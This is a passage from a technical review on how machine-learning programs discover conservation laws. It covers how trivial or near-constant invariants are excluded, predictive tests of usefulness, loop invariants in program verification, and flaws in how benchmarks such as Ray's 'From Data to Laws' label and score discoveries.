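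Teichner and colleagues tested this on a simulated ring of five sites along which ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, move without entering or leaving, so the invariant is the total density. Starting from unequal weights on the five sites, the program reached nearly equal ones in two rounds (0.46, 0.44, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.44), which is close to a plain sum. But they set the spread of the surrogates slightly above the noise, whose size they knew because they had added it. Their proof of convergence also covers only some special starting points and those close to the answer in certain directions, and it doesn't extend to neural networks.

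Researchers who train networks to recognise images without labels have the same difficulty. They typically train the network to give the same output for two altered views of one picture, such as different crops. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that a constant output achieves zero loss, even if the network must also predict the output for a hidden part of the picture, because that output is constant too. Pushing the outputs for different pictures apart helps, but the push stalls as the outputs become alike. In their small-scale experiments, pushing outputs apart gave 51.6 percent accuracy on a classification test, against 55.0 percent with an explicit penalty on collapse. They also distinguish complete collapse from dimensional collapse, where the outputs vary in only a few independent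 ways, and from outputs that vary in many ways but are of little use for classification. A program that returns the energy, its square and its cube as three discoveries has a problem like dimensional collapse.

### Penalties for repeating an invariant

*AI Poincaré 2.0* addresses both constants and repeats, but it needs the equations of motion. Its conservation loss is the scale-free gradient test, the average squared cosine of the angle between a network's gradient and the motion. Shrinking the network's output therefore does not lower the loss. For the spring, the loss is 0 for the energy and 0.5 for x.

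Liu and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights often learned closely related invariants. They therefore train several networks together and add a penalty for gradients that point the same way:

loss = average conservation loss + λ · average overlap

The overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

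If λ is too large, the penalty creates false invariants. Suppose two networks train on the spring, which has only one independent invariant. If both learn the energy, their conservation loss is 0, their overlap is 1 and the total loss is λ. If one learns the energy and the other learns the angle round the circle, their overlap is 0. The angle's gradient points straight along the motion, so its conservation loss is 1, the worst possible. The average conservation loss is then 0.5, and so is the total. When λ is above 0.5, this second solution has the lower loss, even though the angle changes steadily and is not conserved. Liu and colleagues derived this threshold and saw the switch near 0.5 in their experiments. They set λ to 0.02 for their main results.

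Adriazola and colleagues avoid this trade-off by training the networks one at a time and dividing by a measure of novelty instead of adding a penalty. They scale the new network's gradient to length 1 and divide its conservation loss by the squared length of its component perpendicular to all the earlier gradients. A repeat has no such component, so its loss becomes infinite. For the spring, once the program has found the energy, the numerator and denominator are equal for every other candidate, so each gets a loss of exactly 1 and a clock cannot be accepted as an invariant at any setting. This calculation is an illustration, since their method stops at one invariant for a system of two variables.

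Safeguards against trivial answers can also remove real ones. Liu and colleagues tested their program on waves in shallow water, where a conserved quantity is a sum over the whole channel. The total of the wave's slope is always zero if the water is flat at both ends, whatever happens in between. To exclude quantities like this, they gave the program only the absolute values of the slopes. They did the same for an equation that describes light in optical fibres, and there the program missed the momentum, a real conserved quantity, because momentum can't be calculated from the absolute values alone.

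### Local and global invariants

We can learn little about the system as a whole from some formulas, even if they vary between trajectories and differ from every earlier discovery. This is because the flow-box theorem gives d − 1 local invariants near any state that is not at rest. Trajectories there run side by side, like lanes on a road, and the values of these invariants only identify which trajectory the system is on.

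Three bodies moving in a plane under gravity have 12 variables, and so 11 local invariants. Physicists recognise four of them as conservation laws: energy, angular momentum and momentum in each of two directions. Liu and colleagues' program counted 11 when its networks could represent any smooth function. It counted four when Liu and colleagues restricted the networks to sums of terms for single bodies and terms for the distances between pairs. The program's agreement with the textbook count therefore depended on a restriction taken from textbook physics. Even with this restriction, the program counted five laws when the masses were in the ratio 400:20:1. Liu and colleagues think this is because the heaviest body barely moves, which makes some approximate laws almost exact.

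The lanes can fail to join up over a larger region, because a trajectory may leave the region and return in another lane, or many lanes may meet at a rest point. Adriazola and colleagues look for such failures by training new networks on larger and larger boxes of states. For the system x' = x, y' = y, whose invariant y/x breaks down at the origin, they centred the boxes at (2, 0), so a box reaches the origin when its half-width is 2. At half-widths of 1.5 and 1.9 the loss was small everywhere, but at 2.1 it jumped near the origin. For the spring, the loss stayed small at every box size. The spring also has a rest point at the origin, but its invariant x² + v² extends smoothly across it.

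The double pendulum has three local invariants but only one global invariant, its energy. The program recovered all three only on the smallest boxes centred on a gentle motion. Two remained accurate up to a half-width of about 0.63, beyond which the one other than energy gradually failed. Gentle motion alone can therefore appear to obey a second conservation law, which fits Schmidt and Lipson's finding that slow swings produced formulas with separate energy terms for each arm. The measured loss for energy also rose as the boxes grew, even though energy is conserved everywhere, so Adriazola and colleagues had to compare the losses with one another instead of applying a fixed cutoff.

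A candidate's low loss in a larger box is evidence that it is a law, but not proof. In the Hénon–Heiles system, a standard model of a star's motion in a galaxy, the parameter ε determines whether a second global invariant exists. One exists at ε = −1/3, but not at any larger value that Adriazola and colleagues tested. Yet at −0.3 and −0.2 a second candidate kept a low loss in every box, and it did not clearly fail until −0.1. They acknowledge that their method does not detect such laws precisely.

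### The damped oscillator

Adding friction of strength γ to the spring changes the second rule of motion to v' = −x − γv, so the system loses energy. The flow-box theorem still guarantees a nonconstant invariant near any state other than the equilibrium (0, 0), but no continuous one exists on the whole plane. Every trajectory approaches (0, 0), so a continuous function that keeps one value along each trajectory must equal its value at (0, 0) everywhere.

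Liu and colleagues nevertheless derived a formula to compare with their network's output:

H = arctan(v/x) + ln(r)/γ

where r is the distance from the origin. Zimmer (2024), in *Comment on "Machine learning conservation laws from differential equations"*, lists seven errors in their treatment. Zimmer had published a rival analysis, but the main complaint is easy to check. At x = 1 and v = 0, the angle is falling at a rate of 1 and the radius is momentarily steady, so H is changing. The mistake comes from the solutions that Liu and colleagues started from, in which the velocity is not the rate of change of the position. H is an invariant of a different system, one that spirals evenly into the origin.

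Zimmer's corrected invariant, for friction of strength 2γ, is

log(ω²x² + (γx + v)²) − (2γ/ω)(φ − 2πn)

where ω = √(1 − γ²), φ is an angle with tan φ = (γx + v)/(ωx), and n counts the turns round the origin. As the friction goes to zero, this becomes the logarithm of twice the energy. With friction, the formula needs n, and the state (x, v) doesn't reveal how many turns the weight has made. If a program leaves n out, the value jumps once per turn. The formula is therefore a function of the state only in regions that do not go all the way round the origin.

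Liu and colleagues plotted the cosine of H. Zimmer objects that this hides the jump, because the jump is 2π and a cosine repeats every 2π. This is a fair criticism of the plot, but for the evenly spiralling system, the cosine is also a legitimate invariant with one value at each state other than the origin. It forms stripes that become ever tighter towards the centre, a pattern Zimmer considers essentially impossible for a standard network to model.

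The errors don't affect the network's training, which used the equations of motion. The network's conservation loss was highest near γ = 1 and almost zero at γ = 0.01, where it had learned the radius r. The radius is not conserved, but under such weak friction its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the motion, with a squared cosine of at most about 0.0001. The radius changes slowly enough to pass a test of gradient direction at every state, but by an illustrative calculation it shrinks to about 4 percent of its starting value over 100 cycles.

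## Predictive criteria and tests of usefulness

A predictive criterion tests whether a formula helps to forecast something that was not used to find it. For example, using the radius of the weakly damped oscillator to forecast its hundredth cycle would show that the radius is not conserved. Such tests come in three strengths, which exclude different kinds of trivial invariant.

### Three strengths of prediction

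The weakest test is to withhold some points from the recorded runs and check whether the formula still holds on them. This catches formulas that are constant only on the sample, such as xv on the four readings of the spring. Constants and identities still pass, as do near-constants if the tolerance is fixed.

A stronger test changes the conditions, such as a pendulum's energy, mass or length. It exposes laws that fit only the sampled range, such as the approximate angular momentum that Schmidt and Lipson's program found in chaotic data. It also distinguishes an invariant from the value it took in one set of runs. When an oscillator is released from x = 1, x² + v² is still constant, but the equation x² + v² − 4 = 0 is false. Identities also pass this test, because they hold at every energy.

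The strongest test requires the formula to improve a forecast or a proof. Suppose a crude program forecasts the spring in steps of 0.1 time units, adding 0.1v to x and subtracting 0.1x from v each time. The forecast should trace a circle, but it slowly spirals outwards. To correct this, the program moves each forecast state to the nearest point where a chosen formula has its starting value. The table gives the average distance from the true state over one cycle, starting at (2, 0). The figures are illustrative calculations, not taken from a source.

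| Formula held fixed | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.36 |
| 5, or sin²x + cos²x | 0.36 |
| 1/(1000 + x²) | 7.0 |
| xv | 2.5 |
| x² + v² | 0.02 |

A constant has its starting value everywhere, so the program never adjusts the forecast and doesn't improve it. The near-constant makes the forecast worse because it holds x at 2 while v diverges. Once the program holds the energy fixed, adding the square of the energy doesn't improve the forecast further, so the test also detects redundant invariants. Holding the energy fixed improves the forecast even if every recorded run started from x = 2, a case in which comparing trajectories fails.

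The test can still rank xv above the energy if it scores only the last step. Holding xv at zero freezes the forecast at (2, 0), which is very inaccurate for most of the cycle, but the spring returns almost exactly to (2, 0) at the end. At that step, the error is 0.03 for xv and 0.04 for the energy.

### Choosing invariants by their effect on forecasts

Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, built a search around the strongest test. A prediction network first forecasts a sequence of states. The program then measures how far a candidate g drifts over that forecast:

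drift = Σ |g(first state) − g(forecast state)|²

The method adjusts the prediction network's weights slightly to reduce the drift in g over a forecast, forecasts again, and scores g by the error of the second forecast. If g is constant, the drift is zero for any forecast, so the weights don't change and the second forecast is the same as the first.

The same point follows from a theorem in the paper that bounds the gap between training and test error. The bound normally grows with d, the number of variables, but enforcing g replaces d with m, the dimension of the set of states that share a value of g. Useful invariants have an m between 0 and d. A constant g gives m = d, which leaves the bound unchanged. A g that differs at every state gives m = 0, and enforcing it stops the forecast from moving at all. The gap is then almost zero because the forecast is equally wrong on training and test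 data.

For an ideal pendulum and an ideal spring, Alet and colleagues listed every formula up to a size limit whose physical units made sense, which gave 41,460 candidates for the pendulum and 72,372 for the spring. They tuned the constants in each formula for low variance and kept the formulas that varied at least 100 times less on real sequences than on random ones, which left 210 and 219. They then used the forecasting test to select p² − 2.99 cos q for the pendulum, where q is the angle and p the momentum, and q² + 1.002p² for the spring. The exact coefficients are 3 for the pendulum and 1 for the spring.

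The pendulum formula cut the forecast error from 0.0563 to 0.0423, almost the same as the true law's 0.0422. For the spring, the error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0165, and the true law did slightly worse, at 0.0166. A difference of 0.0001 is too small to distinguish the true law from a close rival. A contrast criterion had also made the forecasting test easier by removing over 99 percent of the candidates beforehand.

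The test gave a more impressive result on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a real pendulum, which loses energy to friction. The program chose p² − 2.39 cos q, and enforcing it loosely cut the error by more than a factor of ten. Loose enforcement also outperformed a network that conserved energy exactly. A usefulness test can therefore find a law that holds only approximately in the data and that a strict test of constancy would reject.

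But a quantity can be useful for prediction without being a law of motion. For example, keeping a hand the same colour from frame to frame improves a video forecast. When Alet and colleagues applied the method to videos of objects sliding down a ramp, the learned quantities responded to the moving object, the edge of the table and, in some clips, the experimenter's hand.

The size of a formula's variation matters here as well. The formula 1/(1000 + x² + v²) is an exact function of the energy, but its drift is about a trillion times smaller than that of x² + v² (another illustrative calculation). At the step sizes Alet and colleagues tried, it would barely move the weights, so the program would discard it along with the constants.

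### Two successors from 2026

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) avoids the scale problem by dividing the correction by the squared length of the formula's gradient. Bao trained DreamerV3, a network that predicts video, on clips of a swinging pendulum, then searched for a polynomial in the network's internal variables whose variance within trajectories was low relative to its total variance. In three separately trained networks, the polynomial found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy, although the search did not use the energy.

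When the networks forecast 50 frames without new input, this quantity drifted. Correcting the drift lowered the forecast error by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent. Bao also enforced 20 random polynomials on each network, which raised the error by a median of 53.9 percent. As another control, Bao trained networks on a damped pendulum, which has no continuous invariant except constants. The same search found nothing that stayed constant in those networks.

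In one of the three networks, however, 7 of the 20 random polynomials lowered the error, and the best lowered it by 21.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the energy-like quantity. Bao doesn't know why. If the search had chosen its formula only by the improvement in forecasts, it would have picked a random polynomial for this network. The improvement is better evidence when a separate test has already shown that the quantity is conserved. Even then, it is modest evidence here, because Bao fitted the polynomial and measured the improvement on the same 52 trajectories.

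Saltzis and Tefas (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, forecast using only conserved quantities. Their network turns a state and its time into a short list of numbers, and an exact inverse turns that list and any other time into the predicted state at that time. They prove that the forecast error on the training data is zero if and only if the numbers stay constant along each recorded trajectory. The network cannot give every state the same numbers, because the inverse has to recover each state.

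This excludes constants without selecting the energy. For the spring, one perfect solution is the pair

x cos t − v sin t and x sin t + v cos t

which gives the position and velocity at time zero. Both numbers stay constant, but they need a clock as well as the state, and they only record where the run began. Saltzis and Tefas acknowledge that forecasting leaves a whole family of such descriptions equally good. To read the energy from their networks, they fitted polynomials to the known energy (with an R² above 0.944, where 1 is a perfect fit).

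The program in *From Data to Laws* separates prediction from discovery because the two had interfered with each other in earlier versions. It uses its prediction network only to report the error of 16-step forecasts.

### Accurate forecasts without the law

A network can also forecast well without having learned the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the orbits of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces and ran symbolic regression on the forces it predicted. The resulting law did not resemble Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

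Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to giving the network positions as 7,000 separate bins per axis with no built-in order. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training. The network then fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when given a long history of positions, but computed something close to Newton's force when given only the most recent ones. The ellipse is a real regularity, and its size determines the planet's energy, so good forecasts favoured a true description in both cases but did not determine which one.

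A network may also contain an invariant without using it. In *The Objective Decides* (2026), Liao and Cao read a pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that predicts the next state. They then overwrote the energy signal with the value from another state, and the change in the forecast was uncorrelated with the change in energy (−0.01). When they used the same internal activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97. The position and velocity already determine the next state, so a one-step forecast doesn't need the energy, whereas the turning point depends on it directly. Tests of usefulness should therefore use forecasts that are hard to make without the invariant, such as long ones.

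### "Prediction Is Not Physics"

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured both forecasts and conservation in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a student project from a Yale course with one random seed per condition. They simulated a projectile, a pendulum and a weight on a spring of stiffness 10, in runs of 200 steps of 0.005 seconds each. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce the change from one state to the next. They then chained these changes into full trajectories and measured how much the energy fluctuated within each one.

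| System | Mean squared forecast error | Energy fluctuation, simulated data | Energy fluctuation, diffusion model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The model failed to conserve energy even though it received a learned invariant as an input and, after each step, a correction pushed the state towards its starting energy, as estimated by another network.

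The ratios make the failure look larger than it is. True energy does not fluctuate, so the third column contains only the simulation's numerical error, and a more precise simulation would raise the ratio without any change in the model. If the pendulum's starting angles and speeds were spread evenly over their stated ranges, the energies of different runs had a standard deviation of about 3.3, and a fluctuation of 0.023 is 0.7 percent of that. The forecast error alone would produce a fluctuation of about this size. A mean squared error of 0.00034 is a typical error of 0.018, which changes the energy by about 0.03 when the rate of rotation is 1.7. (These estimates are not from the paper, and the last one assumes physical units.) The energy fluctuation and the forecast error may therefore be largely the same error in different units. Vafa and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model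 can forecast well without having learned the law.

In the project's second experiment, Bukowski and colleagues trained networks to find invariants, using two terms in the loss. A consistency term penalised the squared change in the output between consecutive steps, and a variance floor penalised outputs that differed too little between runs, to guard against collapse. Some networks had a third term that pulled the output towards the true energy at the start of each run. The table gives R², here the squared correlation between the output and the energy.

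| Training | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency and variance floor | 0.711 | 0.00056 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with energy labels | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

The word "weak" describes the label term's weight in the loss, 0.2, more than the information the labels provide. They gave the network the energy of every starting state, in as many as 500,000 pendulum runs. Ordinary regression on those labels might have done as well without the consistency term.

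### What the unlabelled networks learned

Bukowski and colleagues explain the low scores by saying that many quantities are conserved and only one is the energy, so the network needs labels to choose it. This is reasonable for the projectile, whose horizontal velocity is also conserved, but it doesn't explain the scores for the spring and the swinging pendulum. Those systems each have one degree of freedom, and each trajectory traces the whole closed curve of states that share its energy. An exact invariant has one value on that curve, so it must be a function of the energy. Bao also notes that energy is essentially the only nontrivial invariant of such a pendulum.

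That leaves two possibilities. The network may have learned a function that both rises and falls as energy increases, such as the squared distance from the average energy. If the energies are distributed symmetrically around their average, this function has no correlation with energy even though it is perfectly conserved. Or the network may have learned something that isn't conserved but changes slowly.

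The short time step makes the second possibility easy. On a spring of stiffness 10, the average squared velocity is 10 times the variance of the position. In one step of 0.005 seconds, the average squared change in position is therefore

10 × 0.005² = 0.00025

of its variance. (This estimate comes from no source.) If the two terms have equal weight, a network that outputs the position, scaled to reach the variance floor, avoids 99.975 percent of the penalty for a constant output. Switching to an exact invariant would save only the remaining 0.025 percent. The figure for small swings of the pendulum is almost the same.

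Training can stop at a quantity that is not conserved. In another of the project's results, a simpler network, a weighted sum of polynomial and trigonometric terms, was trained on energy labels but settled on a formula dominated by ω², the square of the pendulum's rate of rotation. That formula is roughly the kinetic energy, which rises and falls on every swing. The network's R² was 0.781 and reached 0.9998 only with more data and longer training.

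Bao's ratio of variance within trajectories to total variance would show whether the output is a conserved quantity or a slowly changing one. The ratio is zero for any exact function of the energy. For the position it would be about 0.6, because each run lasts one second, about half a cycle. Plotting the output against the energy would also distinguish the two, since a function of the energy forms a thin curve and the position forms a cloud. Bukowski and colleagues report only R² for the unlabelled networks. Until someone runs one of these tests, the slowly changing quantity seems at least as likely as the conserved one.

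The same estimate suggests that a better loss would compare the first and last states of each run instead of neighbouring ones. Half a cycle after any moment, the position has the same size and the opposite sign, so this change would raise the position's penalty from 0.00025 to about 4 times its variance. The penalty for an exact invariant would still be zero.

### Invariants that help to prove programs correct

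Programmers also look for invariants, and for them a proof takes the place of the forecast. A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that remains true on every pass through a loop. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give the example of a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is no longer positive. The task is to prove that x > y at the end. A suitable invariant has to meet three conditions:

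1. It is true when the loop starts.
2. If it is true before a pass, it is true afterwards.
3. Together with the fact that the loop has ended, it implies the property to be proved.

The statement "true" meets the first two conditions in any program, just as the constant 7 is conserved in any physical system. The third condition excludes it, along with weak statements such as x ≥ 0, which would still allow x and y both to be 0 at the end. The statement 5x + 3y = 300 meets all three conditions. It is true at the start, and it stays true because each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it. It also implies that x is at least 60 when y is 0 or less.

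Two recent benchmarks score invariants written by language models by whether they speed up a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses 866 programs from a software verification competition. The verifier checks in parallel whether the model's invariant is correct and whether the property to be proved follows from it. In one example, the property is that x is never 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but useless, while "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" proves the property, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

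OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, wrote correct invariants for 710 of the 866 programs. These invariants helped the verifier solve only 21 programs that it could not solve alone under a 60-second limit, and only one under a 500-second limit. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time on invariants from the three best models. In 19, the model had restated the property to be proved, which leaves the verifier with the original problem. Another 9 invariants were trivial, such as simple bounds on a variable, and only 7 were wrong.

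Pinto and colleagues discard the invariants "true" and "false", then grade the rest from 0 to 3. An incorrect invariant gets 0, a correct one that doesn't prove the property gets 1, one that proves it without saving time gets 2, and one that saves time gets 3. On 123 hard cases, 72.4 percent of GPT-5.2's invariants were correct, but only 37.1 percent saved time. Counting every correct invariant as a success would have roughly doubled the success rate.

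They used the grades to select training data for smaller models, keeping invariants with a 2 or a 3. For the loop above, the verifier's own invariant was a 603-character list of 21 alternative ranges for x and y. A language model shortened it to 5x + 3y = 300, which halved the verification time. Training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on such data raised its share of time-saving invariants from 11.1 to 24.7 percent.

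The grades still leave a gap for invariants that restate a true property. Such an invariant is correct and proves the property, so it would get at least a 2 if the verifier finished. Checking it takes about as long as proving the property directly, so a small variation in timing could lift it to a 3. A rule that required an invariant to cut the original time by a clear margin, such as a tenth, would close most of this gap.

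Program invariants have two advantages over physical ones. The verifier has the full text of the program, so it can check a statement for every possible run instead of only a recorded sample. Someone has also specified the property to prove, which determines what counts as useful. For example, the invariant 5x + 3y = 300 proves that x ends greater than y, but it can't prove that x ends at exactly 60, because it also allows x = 63 and y = −5.

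## How benchmarks score discovery systems

A benchmark runs a discovery program on systems with known laws and counts how many laws it finds. The count depends on a list of right answers and on a rule for deciding whether a formula matches one of them. If either is wrong, a program can score well without discovering anything.

In March 2026, Ray reported in *From Data to Laws* that a new program had made no false discoveries on nine simulated systems. It found a law in each of the four systems that the paper lists as having one and returned "no law" for the other five, although four of those five do conserve something.

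### The constancy gate and the diversity filter

Ray's program trains a neural network to give a nearly constant output along each trajectory, using a ratio of variances to prevent collapse. It repeats this from ten different starting points and keeps the best network. It then collects candidate formulas, some from running PySR on the network's output and some from fitting polynomials directly to the data. Each candidate has to pass two checks on trajectories withheld from training:

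constancy = average of (standard deviation along a trajectory / size of its mean), below 0.01

diversity = (standard deviation of the trajectory averages) / (average standard deviation along a trajectory), above 10

Ray chose 0.01 because true invariants scored about 0.000001 or less, while near-constants in chaotic systems typically scored between 0.01 and 0.1.

To test the diversity filter, Ray removed it and ran the program once on each of six systems. One was the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection with no conservation law. Without the filter, the program accepted a formula with a constancy of 0.00028, far below the limit that was supposed to exclude near-constants. The formula's value was almost the same on every trajectory. With the filter on, the program rejected a similar formula, which had a diversity of about 0.16.

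Such formulas pass the gate because adding a large number to a formula raises its mean without changing its variation. The following example is illustrative and does not come from the paper. For an oscillator of amplitude 1, the position x has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so x + 1000 has a constancy of about 0.71/1000, or 0.0007, and passes easily. The diversity filter rejects it because its average over a full cycle is 1000 at every amplitude, so its diversity is zero.

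The gate can also reject a correct law when the conserved value is zero. Suppose numerical error makes x² + v² fluctuate by 0.001 on the circle of radius 2. Its mean is 4, so its constancy is 0.001/4 = 0.00025. The formula x² + v² − 4 fluctuates by the same amount, but its mean is zero. Ray adds a small number to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.0001, as in the training loss, the constancy is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, a thousand times the limit. Physicists can choose where energy is zero, so whether a correct law passes can depend on that choice.

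Adding a constant to a formula doesn't affect the diversity filter, but rescaling the formula can, because of the same small number, 0.0001. The formula 1/(1000 + x² + v²) is an exact function of the energy, but its averages on the circles of radius 2 and 1 have a standard deviation of only 0.0000015. Dividing that by 0.0001 gives 0.015, so the filter rejects a true invariant. Multiplying the formula by a million would let it pass.

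### Four laws that the labels leave out

The table compares the paper's labels with what mechanics predicts. This comparison and the objections that follow come from checking the paper against textbook physics, not from a published critique.

| System | Paper's label | What the system conserves | Program's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on a spring | Law | Energy | Formula accepted |
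| Two weights, three springs | Law | Energy | Formula accepted |
| Lotka–Volterra (predators and prey) | Law | A logarithmic formula | Formula accepted |
| Hénon–Heiles | Law | Energy | Formula accepted |
| Double pendulum | None | Energy | No law |
| Restricted three-body problem | None | Jacobi constant | No law |
| Burgers equation | None | Spatial mean | No law |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | None | Spatial mean | No law |
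| Lorenz | None | Nothing | No law |

Ray's double pendulum conserves energy because it has no friction, and programs can find this law. Schmidt and Lipson reported the formula in 2009, and *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (2022) describes a method that recovered the energy from trajectories.

The restricted three-body problem describes a small object, such as a spacecraft, moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. Its standard circular form conserves a kind of energy called the Jacobi constant, as *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem* (2025) explains for the same Earth–Moon mass ratio that Ray uses. The constant is C = 2U − v², where v is the speed and U depends only on position. Since v² can't be negative, the spacecraft can never enter a region where 2U is less than C. *Spectral Koopman Approach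 for Reconstructing State-space Geometry of Cislunar Restricted 3-Body Problem* (2026) maps these forbidden regions, which for some values of C completely separate the Earth from the Moon. The Jacobi constant is clearly not trivial, because it can determine whether a spacecraft can reach the Moon.

The Burgers and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations describe how a wave u changes over time. In Ray's simulations the wave lives on a ring, so its right end joins its left. The Burgers equation is

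∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x = ν·∂²u/∂x²

where ν is the viscosity. Adding up both sides around the ring gives

d/dt (total of u) = −[u²/2] + ν[∂u/∂x] = 0

because each bracket is the difference between the values at the two ends, which are the same point. The total therefore never changes, and neither does the mean. The same argument works for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Ray's paper acknowledges that the mean is conserved there but calls it trivial, and says that the Burgers equation has no exact invariant.

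In these data, the mean looks trivial. Every simulation starts from a sum of sine or cosine waves, each of which averages zero around the ring, so the mean is 0 in every run. *Amortized Generative Modeling of Invariant Measures across A Family of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDEs* (Roy and Driscoll, 2026) also sets the mean to zero and omits it from the state description because it carries no information.

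But the mean matters when it can vary. *An explanation of metastability in the viscous Burgers equation* (2016) includes a constant a₀ in the starting wave. This constant sets the mean, and the resulting pattern travels around the ring at speed a₀, so knowing the mean helps predict where the pattern will be. Ray could have made the mean a law worth discovering by adding a different constant to each starting wave.

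Ray's program tested the mean as a candidate for both equations. The gate rejected it, with a constancy of 0.094 for Burgers and 0.406 for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, probably because the program divided a small numerical error by a number close to zero.

### Were the accepted formulas laws?

The program's best result is for the Hénon–Heiles system, where the polynomial fit recovered the exact energy. The other three successes are doubtful.

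In those three systems, Ray gave each trajectory its own physical parameters. For the weight on a spring, the stiffness k and the mass m each ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. On a plot of momentum p against position q, each trajectory is an ellipse whose shape depends on k and m, so ellipses from different runs cross. A formula in q and p alone has only one value at a crossing point, so if it is constant on both ellipses, it must have the same value on both. Repeating this argument from crossing to crossing shows that only a constant formula is conserved on every trajectory. For example, p² + q² is conserved when k and m are both 1, but when k is 1.5 and m is still 1, it drops by a third and recovers twice in every cycle.

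An exact law for all the runs must therefore include k and m. Ray makes this point too, but the network receives only q and p, and the paper lists adding the parameters to the search as future work. The accepted formula for the spring combined trigonometric functions and had a constancy of 0.0001. It can't be an exact law unless the parameters got into it some other way, and its low score may come from an offset.

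For the coupled springs, the paper gives a logarithmic function of the summed momenta as an example of an accepted formula, with a constancy of 0.00001. The two weights are joined to each other and to a wall on either side. The walls push and pull on them, so their total momentum changes at the rate

(p₁ + p₂)' = −k₁q₁ − k₃q₂

where k₁ and k₃ are the stiffnesses of the outer springs. This is not zero in general, so no function of the total momentum is conserved unless it is constant. A near-constant could easily get the reported score. If the total momentum has a standard deviation of 1, then ln(10,000 + p₁ + p₂) has a constancy of about 0.00001 (an illustrative calculation). The diversity filter should have rejected a formula like this, because the total momentum swings around zero in every run. Either the accepted formula differs from the paper's description or the filter did not work as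 described.

Ray's noise test raises the same suspicion. Ray added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the trajectories and reports that the best accepted formulas still had a constancy below 0.001. On a circle of radius 1, errors of that size make the true energy vary by about 20 percent of its mean, which is 20 times the gate's limit. A larger radius would reduce this variation, but the radius would have to be about 200 to bring it below 0.001 of the mean. If the test trajectories were noisy too, formulas with a constancy this low must barely respond to the state.

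### False discoveries against missed laws

Even if all four accepted formulas were correct, the program would have found laws in only four of the eight systems that have one. The false discovery rate, the share of accepted formulas that are wrong, does not count the four systems the program missed. A program that always printed "no law" would make no false discoveries on any benchmark. Its output would match Ray's labels for five of the nine systems, but it would match the corrected labels only for Lorenz.

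Ray also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted formulas that are right with the share of laws found. F1 is zero whenever a program makes no correct discovery, so it can't be above zero on a system with no law. On the Lorenz system, F1 is zero whether the program correctly finds nothing, as it does with the filter, or accepts a near-constant, as it does without it. Yet the paper reports an F1 of 0.89 on the restricted three-body problem and 0.33 on the double pendulum for a rival method, a network that learns a Hamiltonian, even though it labels both systems as having no law. The scoring apparently counted some of the network's formulas as correct.

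*AI Poincaré* (2020) records such failures more clearly. A table lists known conserved quantities and shows whether the program found a formula for each. The double pendulum's energy at large swings and the energy of three gravitating bodies are both marked "No".

Even experts' lists of conserved quantities can be incomplete. According to IAIFI, the program SID found 14 conserved quantities in a fluid mechanics problem where experts had known of 12, and 3 in an atmospheric chemistry problem where they had known of 2. A benchmark based on the experts' lists would have counted the three new quantities as false discoveries. Someone therefore has to check each unexpected formula against the equations of motion before counting it as wrong.

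### Recitation of known equations

A language model can also score well without discovering anything, because its training data includes the textbooks that benchmark equations come from. Given variables named "mass", "velocity" and "kinetic energy", it can write ½mv² without using the data. The formula is true and informative, but producing it doesn't show whether the model can find a law that nobody has written down.

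In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on a standard set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures by repeatedly asking it for formulas. The error fell abruptly within the first few attempts. They interpret this as recall, since a search guided by data should improve gradually.

Their benchmark has 239 problems of two kinds. They made 111 of them by rearranging Feynman equations to solve for a different variable and dropping any that a language model could answer without data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemistry problem, for example, the rate at which a substance of concentration A reacts might include the standard term −kA and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

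As a control, Shojaee and colleagues tested models given the problem description but no data. The best of these, GPT-4o-mini, got 7.2 percent of the rearranged equations right. On the problems with invented terms, the models without data scored zero in every field except physics, where GPT-4o-mini got 4.5 percent. Rearranging an equation protects against recitation less well than inventing terms, because a model that has memorized the original can rearrange it. A stronger model than the one used to screen the problems could probably do this more often.

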